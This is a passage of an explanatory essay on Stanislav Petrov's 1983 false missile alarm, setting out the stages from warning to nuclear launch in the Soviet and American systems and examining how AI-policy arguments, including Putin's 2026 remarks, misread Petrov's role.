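# Warning assessment and launch authority in arguments that cite Stanislav Petrov

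## What happened in September 1983, and what are the steps from an alert to a nuclear launch?

Stanislav Petrov (1939–2017) was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was in charge of the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches, in a bunker south of Moscow. The system raised an alert for one missile launched from the United States, then for four more. Petrov correctly judged that the alert was false. Short accounts such as the US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* (2020) credit that judgment with preventing a mistaken retaliatory strike and perhaps a large-scale nuclear war. He is now often cited in arguments over how much of nuclear command people should hand to machines.

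The alert looked real. In a 2013 BBC interview, which the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of failures of automated systems) reproduces in part, Petrov recalled a siren and a red screen showing the word "launch". As the number of reported launches rose to five, the computers changed the message to "missile strike". Petrov told TIME in 2015, in remarks the database also reproduces, that the satellites reported the launches "with the highest degree of certainty". The alert also came at a bad time, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov doubted the alert mainly because he believed a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016).

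Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the position of Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch that night. It was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up, looking at the American missile fields from a grazing angle. Its designers had chosen the angle so that a long path through the atmosphere would absorb stray background light. Near the autumn equinox, however, the satellite, the sun and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. High clouds over Malmstrom could then reflect sunlight into the infrared sensors in a way that resembled the hot gases of a missile's exhaust. More "launches" would have appeared as other clouds caught the light. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, because it depends on clouds having been there that day. It is a good guess, because the geometry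 fits and because the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic the next year to watch the same fields from a second angle.

### From a sensor to an order

Oko was one part of a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to watch for attack and direct its nuclear forces. American NC3 consists of perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which also cites an official estimate of $154 billion to sustain and modernize it from 2025 through 2034.

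A warning system first has to detect something. Three steps follow. Warning assessment is the judgment of whether the alert reflects a real launch. Attack characterization is the estimate of who is attacking, with how many missiles, and against what targets. The launch decision is the choice of whether to use nuclear weapons in reply. The American system shows the divisions between these steps best, because public documents describe them and different people carry them out.

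Two sources give most of the detail. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators on the Armed Services Committee, investigated the warning system after a run of false alerts. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describes the sensors, the command posts and the conference calls that link them. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examines a 2011 instruction from Strategic Command, the military command responsible for American nuclear forces. Parts of the instruction remain secret, and a later one may have replaced it, but Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

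### Detection

Sensors and computers detect a launch. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a burning rocket motor, and computers compare it with signatures from earlier launches. Ground radars then track the missile. According to Hart and Goldwater, in an attack by both submarine-launched and land-based missiles, satellites would detect the missiles shortly after launch, coastal radars would detect the submarine-launched ones within minutes, and the northern early-warning radars would detect the land-based ones several minutes later.

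Other things can look like launches, including the aurora, solar glare and interference, according to Strategic Command. Engineers can make the sensors less sensitive, but the sensors may then miss a real missile. According to the 2011 instruction, this balance can be adjusted, but no setting will eliminate anomalous reports.

Warning centres therefore handle many alerts, and their staff spend much of their time finding harmless explanations for them. In 1979 American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences on events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and another 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69.

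### Warning assessment

To judge whether an alert is real, officers need to know the raw sensor readings, the condition of the equipment, and roughly how a real attack would unfold. Above all, they want a second, independent source.

Two-sensor confirmation is the rule that two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, must both detect an attack before anyone treats the warning as confirmed. American officials call the underlying method "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service describes as using two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. A cloud that reflects sunlight into an infrared sensor, for example, will not appear on radar as a warhead. A second satellite at another angle, like the one the Soviet Union added after 1983, helps identify a reflection, but it still relies on the same infrared light. Confirmation takes time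 because the radars cannot detect a missile until it has risen into their view.

In the United States this judgment belongs to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attack on North America. Under the 2011 instruction, its commander "validates, characterizes, assesses, and warns". In 1980 NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: one at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, one in the Pentagon, and a reserve post in Maryland. These posts also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that detect submarine-launched missiles, so their duty officers could compare NORAD's analysis with some of the readings behind it. All other sensor data went only to NORAD.

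When a signal was ambiguous, the four posts opened a Missile Display Conference, a call among duty officers. The call ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. In the late 1970s, NORAD gave this judgment as a level of confidence, which determined how far the call escalated. A threat assessment with medium or high confidence led directly to a Missile Attack Conference, the top level.

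If officers dismiss a real attack, the country loses minutes it cannot get back, and perhaps bombers and command posts that could have escaped. If they accept a false warning, they lead others to act on it. Strategic Air Command could order bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start their engines at a very early stage, and until mid-1980 its duty officer had instructions to do so on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice as prudent because senior civilian and military leaders still had to make many more decisions before the bombers could be sent to attack. This fairly describes the formal procedure, but it leaves out how Soviet officers might have interpreted American bombers preparing to fly, which is a danger of a false warning even if no American leader is fooled.

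The American military does not always weigh these errors equally. For short-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, the 2011 instruction describes a policy of "assured" warning, under which commanders accept more false reports in order to raise the alarm quickly, since troops lose little by taking shelter unnecessarily. For warning of a nuclear attack on the homeland, the same instruction leaves "little room for error" and requires information that is timely, accurate and unambiguous. Hayes doubts that anyone can count on unambiguous information in a real crisis, and the record of routine false detections supports his doubt.

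### Attack characterization

A genuine warning can still mislead. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of a training exercise. Launches from that area were not unusual, but Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported to the president's national security adviser that the "fan" of one track, the area where the missile might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre convened a Threat Assessment Conference in response. The participants already knew that a missile was in the air and needed to find out where it was going.

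Something similar happened when North Korea tested a ballistic missile in January 2022. Early readings suggested that it might reach the Aleutian Islands or California, and the command responsible for defending North America briefly acted as if it could, according to CNN's *Early warning systems first suggested North Korean missile could hit US*. Such readings are often wrong, and analysts routinely discard them as better data arrive.

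Characterization draws on the missiles' launch points, tracks, types, number and predicted impact areas, and becomes clearer as the flight goes on. In the American system, a cell in the warning centre characterizes the attack and passes its recommendation to NORAD's commander, Strategic Command and the Pentagon. The 2011 instruction limits NORAD's assessment to attacks on North America. Regional commanders report on attacks against American forces and allies in their areas, and Strategic Command takes over if a regional commander cannot do so.

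In the 1980 procedure, this was the main purpose of the Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in more senior people, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The participants were to determine the nature of the threat and order the first measures to protect the forces. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, gives the launch of airborne command posts as an example. There were four such conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The Kuril launch led to one, a decaying rocket body in low orbit led to another, and false data inside the warning system led to the other two.

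An error at this step distorts the leader's choice. If officers overcount the missiles, a limited strike looks like an attempt to destroy the whole nuclear force, and waiting looks reckless. If they name the wrong attacker, the leader may retaliate against a country that did nothing. More states have nuclear weapons now than in 1983, so this second danger deserves more attention than it gets in discussions that assume a conflict between Washington and Moscow.

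Warning assessment and characterization are separate questions, but the evidence for one often bears on the other. Petrov, for example, took the size of the reported attack, a matter of characterization, as a sign that there was no attack. In the American system, the NORAD commander is responsible for both. The two are more firmly separated from managing the response. Hart and Goldwater asked officers and civilians across the Defense Department whether one command should both assess an attack and manage the response, and found nobody who disagreed with keeping those jobs apart. Both jobs would be done under extreme pressure, and they call for different considerations. The senators recommended preserving the separation, but admitted that there had been little or no formal study of it.

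### The launch decision

Launch authority is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president has it. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council policy, which left the decision to the chief executive, to be made whenever he considered it necessary.

The highest of the three calls in the 1980 procedure was the Missile Attack Conference, which was meant to bring in the president. No one had ever convened one when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980. In the earlier Cold War version of the procedure, the most senior participant in a call at this level decided whether the situation required the president to join, according to the National Security Archive. The names have since changed, and the 2011 instruction uses the names National Event and National Threat conferences.

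Under the current procedure described by the Congressional Research Service, the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders. They would present their assessment of the attack and explain the options. The president could choose one of the prepared war plans that a military aide carries in a satchel (the "football") or, if there were time, ask Strategic Command for an alternative. To give the order, the president would prove his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a personal card, and Strategic Command would carry it out. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, when he chaired the Joint Chiefs, said he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. General Robert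 Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has written that officers must follow an order provided that it is legal and comes from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about an order's legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

The president needs the warning centre's assessment, but he also has to judge things that no sensor can measure: which forces would survive if he waited, what the attacker seems to want, what each option would destroy, and whether a reply would end the war or widen it. Even if he knows that missiles are coming, he may still choose to hold back. An American president can also order a nuclear strike with no warning of attack, because the United States has never renounced using nuclear weapons first. A mistaken launch is far more serious than a mistaken warning because nobody can recall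 a ballistic missile, whereas bomber crews who start their engines on a false alarm can shut them down.

### How much time the decision leaves for the warning

A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. If the president wants to fire before the attack damages American forces or the command system, every step from identifying the launch to sending the order must happen within that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

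How much then rests on the warning depends on when a state plans to fire:

- **Launch on warning** means firing after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has exploded.
- **Launch under attack** means firing after the first warheads have exploded and while others are still arriving. Authors differ on this one. The Congressional Research Service uses it for a launch before most of the attacking warheads have detonated, which would include launch on warning.
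- **Retaliation after attack** means absorbing the strike and firing with the forces that survive.

Under launch on warning, the president may have only the sensors and the people who interpret them to rely on. Under the other two, nuclear explosions would confirm the attack, and there would be none if the sensors had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. The United States has separate sensors to detect nuclear detonations, partly to provide this confirmation.

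American plans keep prompt launch as an option, and analysts disagree over whether they should. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War. If a president had launched in response to one within the 30 minutes, the United States would have started a nuclear war over an attack that had not happened. Defenders reply that the president can always wait, and that presidents and their advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. The two sides can both be partly right, because a president is free to wait, but having only ten minutes to decide could make the decision less careful.

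How far a false warning gets toward a launch therefore depends on the system's posture and on the people at each later step. Petrov worked at the first step. He assessed a warning from a single kind of sensor, with several levels of command above him and no power to order a strike, so it is unclear what his case can prove about the last step.

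## What was Petrov's duty, and what could his report have set off?

Petrov's job was to judge the alerts that Oko produced and pass his judgment to the next command post. He worked at Serpukhov-15, where one division of the Soviet early-warning army operated the satellites. That army was part of the Air Defence Forces, while the land-based strategic missiles belonged to a separate service, the Strategic Rocket Forces. Any order to launch those missiles would have come through the General Staff, the central headquarters of the Soviet military. Petrov had no authority to order a launch, although D'Alessandro (2018), in *The Man Who Saved the World*, wrote that he "refused to order the launch" of nuclear weapons.

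Forden and colleagues say the duty of Petrov's centre was to validate any satellite warning of a surprise attack. Its officers would then forward validated warnings to the main early-warning command centre. This is warning assessment, the first of the three steps.

Computers did the detecting. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, they processed the satellite data automatically and produced an assessment, while the operators could also look at the picture from the sensors. The software had different messages for a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. That night its message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". This change was also a rough first step in characterizing the attack. Petrov and his crew were the first human check on the computers' output.

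### His instructions

Almost no public documents exist on Soviet nuclear incidents, so most of what outsiders know about Petrov's instructions comes from Petrov. In the BBC's 2013 interview, he said the protocol was very clear that the decision had to rest on the computer readouts and belonged to the duty officer. No rule set how long he could think before reporting a strike, though everyone knew that each second of delay left the leaders less time. RFE/RL described his orders more simply, saying he was to pass the warning up the chain of command.

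These instructions are hard to reconcile. An officer can validate warnings only if he is free to reject one, and having to follow the readout leaves him very little to validate. The BBC's writer stressed the readout and called Petrov's conduct a breach of his instructions and a dereliction of duty, but Petrov told the BBC, "That was my job." Shuster (2017) reports in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* that when TIME telephoned Petrov in 2015, he called the talk of heroism nonsense and said he had just been doing his job.

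The way his superiors treated him gives some support to Petrov's view. General Yuri Votintsev, whose memoirs made the incident public in the 1990s, wrote that Petrov had acted correctly. Petrov received a reprimand, but for mistakes in the logbook. He believed that the investigators wanted to blame the alarm on human error so that nobody would have to admit the system had gone into service too early. If he had plainly disobeyed an order, they would have had a much stronger charge than logbook mistakes. This evidence is not strong, since a trial for disobedience would also have exposed Oko's faults. Still, it is most likely that the decision was his to make and that he based it on evidence he was supposed to ignore under the protocol.

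### Whether he reported the alert

Accounts also differ on whether Petrov told his superiors that the alert was a false alarm or told them nothing.

The first-hand evidence consists of interviews Petrov gave long afterwards. David Hoffman of the Washington Post published one in 1999, interviewed him again in 2006, and used this material in *The Dead Hand*, his 2009 history of the end of the Cold War arms race. The BBC spoke to Petrov in 2013, TIME in 2015 and the radio programme The World in 2016. GBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) draws on the interview with The World. The Sun Journal, an American newspaper, also quotes him at length.

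Other accounts retell earlier reporting. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) follows Hoffman's book for the events of the night, and *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) combines the Post and BBC interviews. The BBC's obituary, *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77*, quotes the BBC's own earlier interview.

| Account | Basis | What Petrov did |
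|---|---|---|
| BBC interview | Petrov, 2013 | The opening has him deciding not to report the missiles. Further down, he calls the duty officer at army headquarters and reports a malfunction. |
| Shuster | Petrov, 2015 | Told his commanders that the alarm was false |
| GBH | Petrov, 2016 | Recorded a system malfunction instead of notifying the chain of command of an attack |
| Sun Journal | Quotes Petrov | Called his superiors and reported a false alarm in a firm voice |
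| Podvig | Hoffman's book and 2006 interview | Reported to the army command centre that he judged the alarm false |
| Korducki | Hoffman's book | Called his commanders and reported a false alarm |
| Sweeney | The Post and BBC interviews | Decided not to notify his superiors |
| BBC obituary | Quotes the 2013 interview | Did not report the missiles to his superiors |

The BBC interview probably explains much of the confusion, since it contains both versions. Petrov did not report an attack, but he did telephone to say that the system had malfunctioned. Writers who kept only the first fact portrayed him as withholding a warning.

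Petrov could hardly have withheld the alert from his superiors, because they apparently had it already. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, drawing on Hoffman's reporting, reports that the alert went automatically to General Staff headquarters. Forden and colleagues thought this possible in 2000, because Petrov's later account suggested that the General Staff was calling him to ask for more information. Podvig now concludes that the alarm apparently went up the whole command chain automatically and that Petrov's assessment followed it by the same route.

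### Why he judged the alert false

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the picture from the sensors did not show the launch that the computer had registered. According to Hoffman's reporting, Petrov decided the alert was false less than five minutes after it began.

Several of his reasons concerned the warning itself. The Soviet military had accepted Oko for service only in December 1982, and its operators knew that it gave false alarms. Petrov also distrusted the alert because it was so strong and clear. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that one could pass them all under those conditions. His reasoning was good, but it ran against the purpose of the checks, which was to make people trust a signal that had passed them.

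Accounts such as Korducki and Physics Today often include among his reasons that the ground radars showed no missiles. This deserves less weight than his other reasons. The radars could give Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning, so they would have detected a real attack only about halfway through its flight. Five minutes after the first alert, they would have shown nothing even if the attack was real. The lack of radar detections became strong evidence later, when real missiles would have come over the horizon. Petrov told the BBC that he felt sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had exploded.

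His best-known reason was of a different kind, attack characterization. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told Hoffman. His training had taught him to expect hundreds, so a report of five was much more likely if the system had malfunctioned than if the Americans were attacking.

The argument that "nobody starts a war with five missiles" is sound as long as Petrov's training was right about American plans. It would have failed against a small opening strike, such as a few missiles meant to kill the Soviet leaders before they could give orders. Some Soviet officers feared such a strike. Colonel General Ivan Yesin, who handled medium-range missiles on the main staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces in 1983, told an interviewer for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse* that the main threat was a quick strike on the Kremlin with the new American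 missiles planned for Europe. Those missiles were not yet in place that September, and Oko was watching Montana, but the fear shows that the argument applied to only one kind of war. It would also have misled Petrov if someone had fired a few missiles by accident or without authority.

The number of missiles reported was also partly luck. If sunlight on clouds caused the alert, as Forden and colleagues think, then the weather over Montana determined how many missiles the computer counted. More clouds at the right angle might have produced fifty false launches from the same fault. Petrov would still have doubted the system, but his most famous argument, from the small number of missiles, would have been much weaker, and with enough clouds it would have supported believing the alert.

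He also relied on a political judgment that no sensor could have supplied. In an interview printed in the Sun Journal, he said that relations with Washington were terrible, but that someone would have to be "completely crazy" to launch such an attack. Podvig also lists as one of the main factors that Petrov did not find an attack out of nowhere credible, even in a tense year.

None of these reasons made him certain. He told TIME he had put the chance of a real attack at 50-50, and told the BBC much the same. In the 2016 interview that GBH used, he said he had decided more on gut feeling than logic, and had told himself he would not cause a third world war.

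This complicates the usual picture of Petrov as the man who read the evidence correctly. An officer who thinks the odds are even, and whose only task is to assess the warning, should report that he cannot tell. Petrov reported in a firm voice that the alarm was false. He went from even odds to a firm report because he considered what would follow if he confirmed an attack that was not happening. That consideration belongs to the launch decision, but he let it into the assessment because he believed his superiors would act on whatever he told them. Given that belief, his choice is easy to defend. It is harder to defend as a general rule for warning officers, because leaders would not learn how uncertain the officer was. The American practice of the late 1970s, in which NORAD reported a level of confidence, at least gave officers a way to report their doubt.

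Petrov thought it was lucky that he had the shift. He said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, whom the army had taught to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm. He may have been right about them, but Soviet officers elsewhere were less obedient than this suggests. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one complied, because the rest recognized the order as a mistake.

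### The command posts above him

Podvig has been the most persistent critic of the claim that Petrov saved the world. He accepts Petrov's account of the night and admires what he did. His objection concerns what would have happened next if Petrov had confirmed the alert. His account of the procedure runs as follows:

1. Oko's computer classified the signal as a launch, raised the alarm and sent it upward automatically.
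2. Three command posts stood above the satellite centre, at the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Officers at each could assess the alarm for themselves.
3. If the General Staff accepted the alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call with the country's leaders. In Soviet times these were probably the general secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff.
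4. If the leaders agreed, they could issue a preliminary command, which readied the forces to retaliate without launching anything.
5. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, which would normally mean nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
6. After that, the leaders could order a launch. They could also decide against it, and might well have done so if only one missile had landed.

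In peacetime the Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. The preliminary command put the weapons in working condition and connected the links that would carry such an order. It also authorized at least one reserve command post to order a launch if that post had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. This scheme included the Perimeter communications system. Since the preliminary command launched nothing, Podvig thinks the leaders would not have needed overwhelming evidence to issue it. He also thinks it was the most they would have done in September 1983.

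*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of the 2001 book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, which Podvig edited, describes another safeguard, under which the Soviet leader could issue a launch order only after the warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. The system sent that signal once the satellites had detected a launch and the radars had confirmed it, or, for launches outside the satellites' view, once radar data had met stricter criteria. In a surprise attack, the satellites' alarm alone would probably have been enough to open the line between the leaders and put the preliminary command before them. But the radars could not have confirmed a false alarm caused by clouds over Montana.

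Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar claim in January 2006, when Petrov received an award in New York. According to its press release, neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would even have considered using nuclear weapons on data from a single source or system. Confirmation would have had to come from several, such as radars, satellites and intelligence reports. A government is not a neutral source on its own nuclear safeguards, but the claim matches the 2001 chapter, written by independent researchers, on the main point.

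Podvig also thinks someone above Petrov would probably have recognized the alarm as false anyway. He used to call this certain, but "probably" is more accurate because nobody can know what would have happened with a different officer on duty. The best evidence for his view comes from earlier alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, the system treated the track of an American calibration missile as a real one. Neither alarm led anyone to start the procedure for retaliation.

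Smaller errors were common. *C3I False Alarms*, a list of Soviet cases, reports that equipment on a passing satellite caused a radar site near Murmansk to issue warning information in August 1981, and that radio noise from the sun caused two other sites to do the same in December 1982. Officers at the higher posts had therefore seen alarms before and had reason to distrust them. But the military treated the alarm of September 1983 as more serious than most and set up a high-level commission, which reported to the minister of defence. The commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

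### Whether Soviet missiles would have waited

The dispute over how much Petrov prevented is mostly about whether the Soviet Union in 1983 planned to launch on warning or to wait for nuclear explosions.

Podvig traces the policy of waiting to the late 1960s. Rival Soviet design bureaus were promoting different missiles and different strategies for using them. The government set up a commission to settle the dispute, and the commission recommended retaliating after an attack. Soviet planners considered launch on warning at the time and rejected it. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force in its silos, so the Soviet Union could expect many of its missiles to survive. It could also retaliate with only a few. One Soviet document suggests that only about 15 percent of the mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80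 targets in the United States.

The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders to detect missiles early. Satellites could in principle double the warning time to about 30 minutes, but leaders who wanted radar to confirm an attack still had to wait for it, so the satellites gave them a second source of warning but no more time to decide.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to prepare for launch under attack as well. It spent heavily on hardening its missiles so that they could take off after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. This spending is some of the best evidence for Podvig's case, because a country that expects to fire before the first explosion has much less reason to build missiles that can fly through the effects of one.

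The 2001 chapter appears to contradict him, since it gives the "counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike" as the main option in Soviet doctrine. Podvig has since attributed this to the translation of a Russian term. Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, noted in a copy of the book's Russian edition that Soviet planners had separate terms for launch on warning (*vstrechnyy*), launch under attack (*otvetno-vstrechnyy*) and retaliation after attack (*otvetnyy*). Western writers often translated *otvetno-vstrechnyy* as launch on warning. According to Khromov, the order for such a strike could go out only after the first explosions on Soviet soil.

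This explanation accounts convincingly for the wording, but it relies heavily on the memory of one well-placed man, Khromov. Podvig does say that nothing in the Soviet documents he has seen contradicts Khromov's account.

Podvig also acknowledges that, despite the policy, the system technically allowed a launch based on warning alone. The leaders would have needed to issue the preliminary command first, but after that only their own plans and their fear of being wrong would have held them back. Russia's published doctrine has since changed, and the 2020 version lists reliable data on a missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed and that the wording may be there to keep an attacker guessing.

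### The case that the danger was greater

Many writers think war would have been likely if Petrov had confirmed the attack. The BBC described retaliation as "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983. Shuster wrote that Soviet leaders would have fired back while the American missiles were still in the air. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command and an advocate of disarmament, argued that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if their officers told them an attack was under way. In his view, people throughout the Soviet system, not only in the Kremlin, expected an attack and were ready to retaliate very quickly.

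The fear of accidental nuclear war was real. In June 1983, according to the National Security Archive, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two countries were moving toward a "red line" of nuclear war through miscalculation. That November, the Soviet defence minister publicly acknowledged that his forces could not tell a NATO exercise from a real attack. SpyCast's *Closer than Cuba* (2026), a podcast from the International Spy Museum, counts two near-misses with accidental nuclear war after the Korean airliner was shot down.

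Yesin's evidence shows how little time Soviet leaders expected to have for a decision. The American Pershing II missiles, the first of which reached West Germany in December 1983, could hit Moscow in six to eight minutes, and Soviet crews needed about three minutes to launch their own medium-range missiles. Yesin reckoned that the general secretary would have had about two minutes to decide, but in exercises the leaders took at least three or four. The missile officers worried most that he would think for too long. People who train on a schedule like that may come to see waiting for an explosion as a way to lose, whatever the written procedure is.

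If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the General Staff would also have had an experienced officer's judgment supporting the computer's warning instead of contradicting it. Petrov told the BBC that if he had reported an attack, nobody would have said a word against it. He was guessing about people he did not command, but he knew the organization well.

Yesin's account supports a launch on warning less clearly than it first seems to. He was describing an attack from Europe, and he accepted that a missile from the United States would have left the general secretary more time. He also said that the Soviet Union would have struck back anyway, though less effectively, with missiles based in its Asian territory. This is close to Podvig's point that a country that can retaliate after an attack has less reason to gamble on a warning.

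Those who think retaliation was likely also have to explain the timing. Radars would have detected real missiles after about a quarter of an hour, but there were no missiles to detect. To launch in response to the false alarm, the leaders would have had to fire either before the radars could confirm the attack or after they had failed to confirm it. They would also have had to set aside the plan to wait for explosions. Frightened leaders might have done this, but their fear alone doesn't show that a launch was likely. Blair's remark about a couple of minutes also fits a short-range attack much better than five missiles from Montana.

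A first strike out of panic is a more troubling possibility. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of foreign counterintelligence at the KGB, feared that Soviet leaders might conclude that the Americans were about to attack and decide to attack first. This would not have required a policy of launch on warning. According to the 2001 chapter, the leader and the minister of defence could have ordered the General Staff's command post to generate the "missile attack" signal by hand, which would have made a launch order possible without any attack. Podvig answers that the Soviet Union had neither a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces nor the ability to carry out a successful one. That makes a panicked first strike less likely, but leaders who panic might still act without a plan.

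The preliminary command was itself risky because it would have removed the main physical barrier to a launch in the middle of a war scare. The 2001 chapter also warns that putting forces on high alert can look like a willingness to use them, so the Americans might have responded if they had noticed. But they might not have noticed, since the Soviet Union had raised the alert of its nuclear forces only a few times before, on a limited scale, and American intelligence had not detected it.

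Podvig argues only that this particular alarm, in this system, was very unlikely to end in a nuclear war, even if Petrov had got it wrong. He applies the same reasoning to the Russian alert over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. But in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), he called an accidental launch after a false alarm one of the serious risks of the American and Russian arsenals. He also told Korducki that it took "courage and guts" to overrule a computerized system that the Soviet military was so proud of.

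The available evidence favors Podvig's view on whether Petrov's report could have led directly to a launch. Indirect paths are harder to rule out, because they depend on what a few sick or frightened men would have done in a situation they never faced. Petrov did not know the odds either. He seems to have believed that a confirmed warning could start a war, and his conduct should be judged by that belief, whether or not it was correct.

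Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence what Petrov's written orders were, or exactly whose agreement the preliminary command required. The 2001 chapter acknowledges that it relies on a handful of unclassified reports, and Podvig's later work relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Podvig finds no evidence that the higher command posts were ready to treat the alarm as real, or that the General Staff considered acting on it. But that lack of evidence means less than it would in the American case, where Hart and Goldwater could count the conferences that duty officers had convened. If the General Staff did call Petrov that night to ask what he was seeing, its officers were at least taking the alarm seriously enough to want a human opinion, and nobody has established what they would have done if he had answered differently.

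## How do arguments about AI turn Petrov's judgment into a launch decision?

Some people who cite Petrov in arguments about AI assume that a different answer from him would have meant war, and conclude that a machine must never decide to launch nuclear weapons. Russian president Vladimir Putin told the story in Moscow on 1 October 2026, at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, a foreign-policy forum. According to RIA Novosti's *Путин напомнил о подвиге ракетчика Петрова, спасшего мир от ядерной войны* (2026), Putin said that AI systems had already begun to make decisions based on their own idea of what was expedient. He added that people could not analyse information as fast as a machine, but they had intuition and could make unobvious decisions that sometimes proved to be the only right ones. He gave Petrov as an example and said that with AI in his place, "everything could have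 turned out quite differently".

Retellings like this leave most of the reasoning unstated. Written out in full, it would run roughly as follows, with the gaps in brackets:

1. In September 1983 a computer reported an American missile attack that was not happening.
2. Petrov, a human being, judged the report to be false.
3. If he had confirmed it, the Soviet Union would have fired its missiles. (This skips the warning assessment at three higher command posts, the attack characterization, and the leaders' launch decision.)
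4. Petrov's judgment therefore prevented a nuclear war.
5. A machine in his place would have believed the report. (This skips the question of which machine. The program that raised the alarm stands in for every program that might assess one.)
6. A machine in his place would therefore have started a nuclear war. (This skips the higher posts and the leaders again, and turns a machine that passes on a warning into one that fires.)
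7. A human being must therefore always make the decision to launch. (Everything up to here was about warning assessment, and nothing connects it to a rule about the launch decision.)

Nobody disputes that the computer was wrong or that Petrov said so, but it is less clear that a confirmed warning would have led to a launch. The evidence favours Podvig's view that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions. Even if Podvig is wrong, the argument for keeping launch decisions in human hands has a problem, because the leaders who would have fired on Petrov's word were also human. If they would have fired more or less automatically, a human launch decision offered very little protection in 1983, and it is odd to propose one as the safeguard now. If they would have stopped to check, their decision did offer protection, but then Petrov was not the only obstacle to a war. An advocate can reply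 that the leaders might or might not have caught the error. This is probably the most sensible view of 1983, but it supports having careful people both assess warnings and decide on launch, which is a broader conclusion than keeping the launch decision human.

A writer can confuse Petrov's judgment with the launch decision in four ways. One is to treat Petrov as the man who could launch missiles, and another is to treat his report as equivalent to retaliation. A third is to equate the 1983 alarm program with any algorithm, and that algorithm with a machine that fires. The fourth is to propose a remedy for a different step from the one that failed. A text can avoid one of these mistakes and still make another. A handful of examples can illustrate the mistakes but can't show how common they are.

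### Petrov as the man who could launch

A writer can imply that Petrov had launch authority without saying so. Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry's television channel, reported Putin's remarks in *Путин вспомнил спасшего мир ракетчика Петрова в контексте угроз от ИИ* (2026) and added its own explanation that if "he" had trusted the system at once and given the command to launch Soviet missiles, the world could have faced a full-scale nuclear war in 1983. The Russian pronoun could refer to Petrov or to the AI in his place, but both readings assume that someone or something in Petrov's position could give the launch command.

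According to RT en Español's *Putin evoca al héroe soviético que evitó la guerra nuclear* (2026), Petrov doubted the alert, "refrained from responding" and so averted a nuclear war. He did respond in the only way open to him, by telephoning his superiors, but he had no authority to decide whether to launch missiles.

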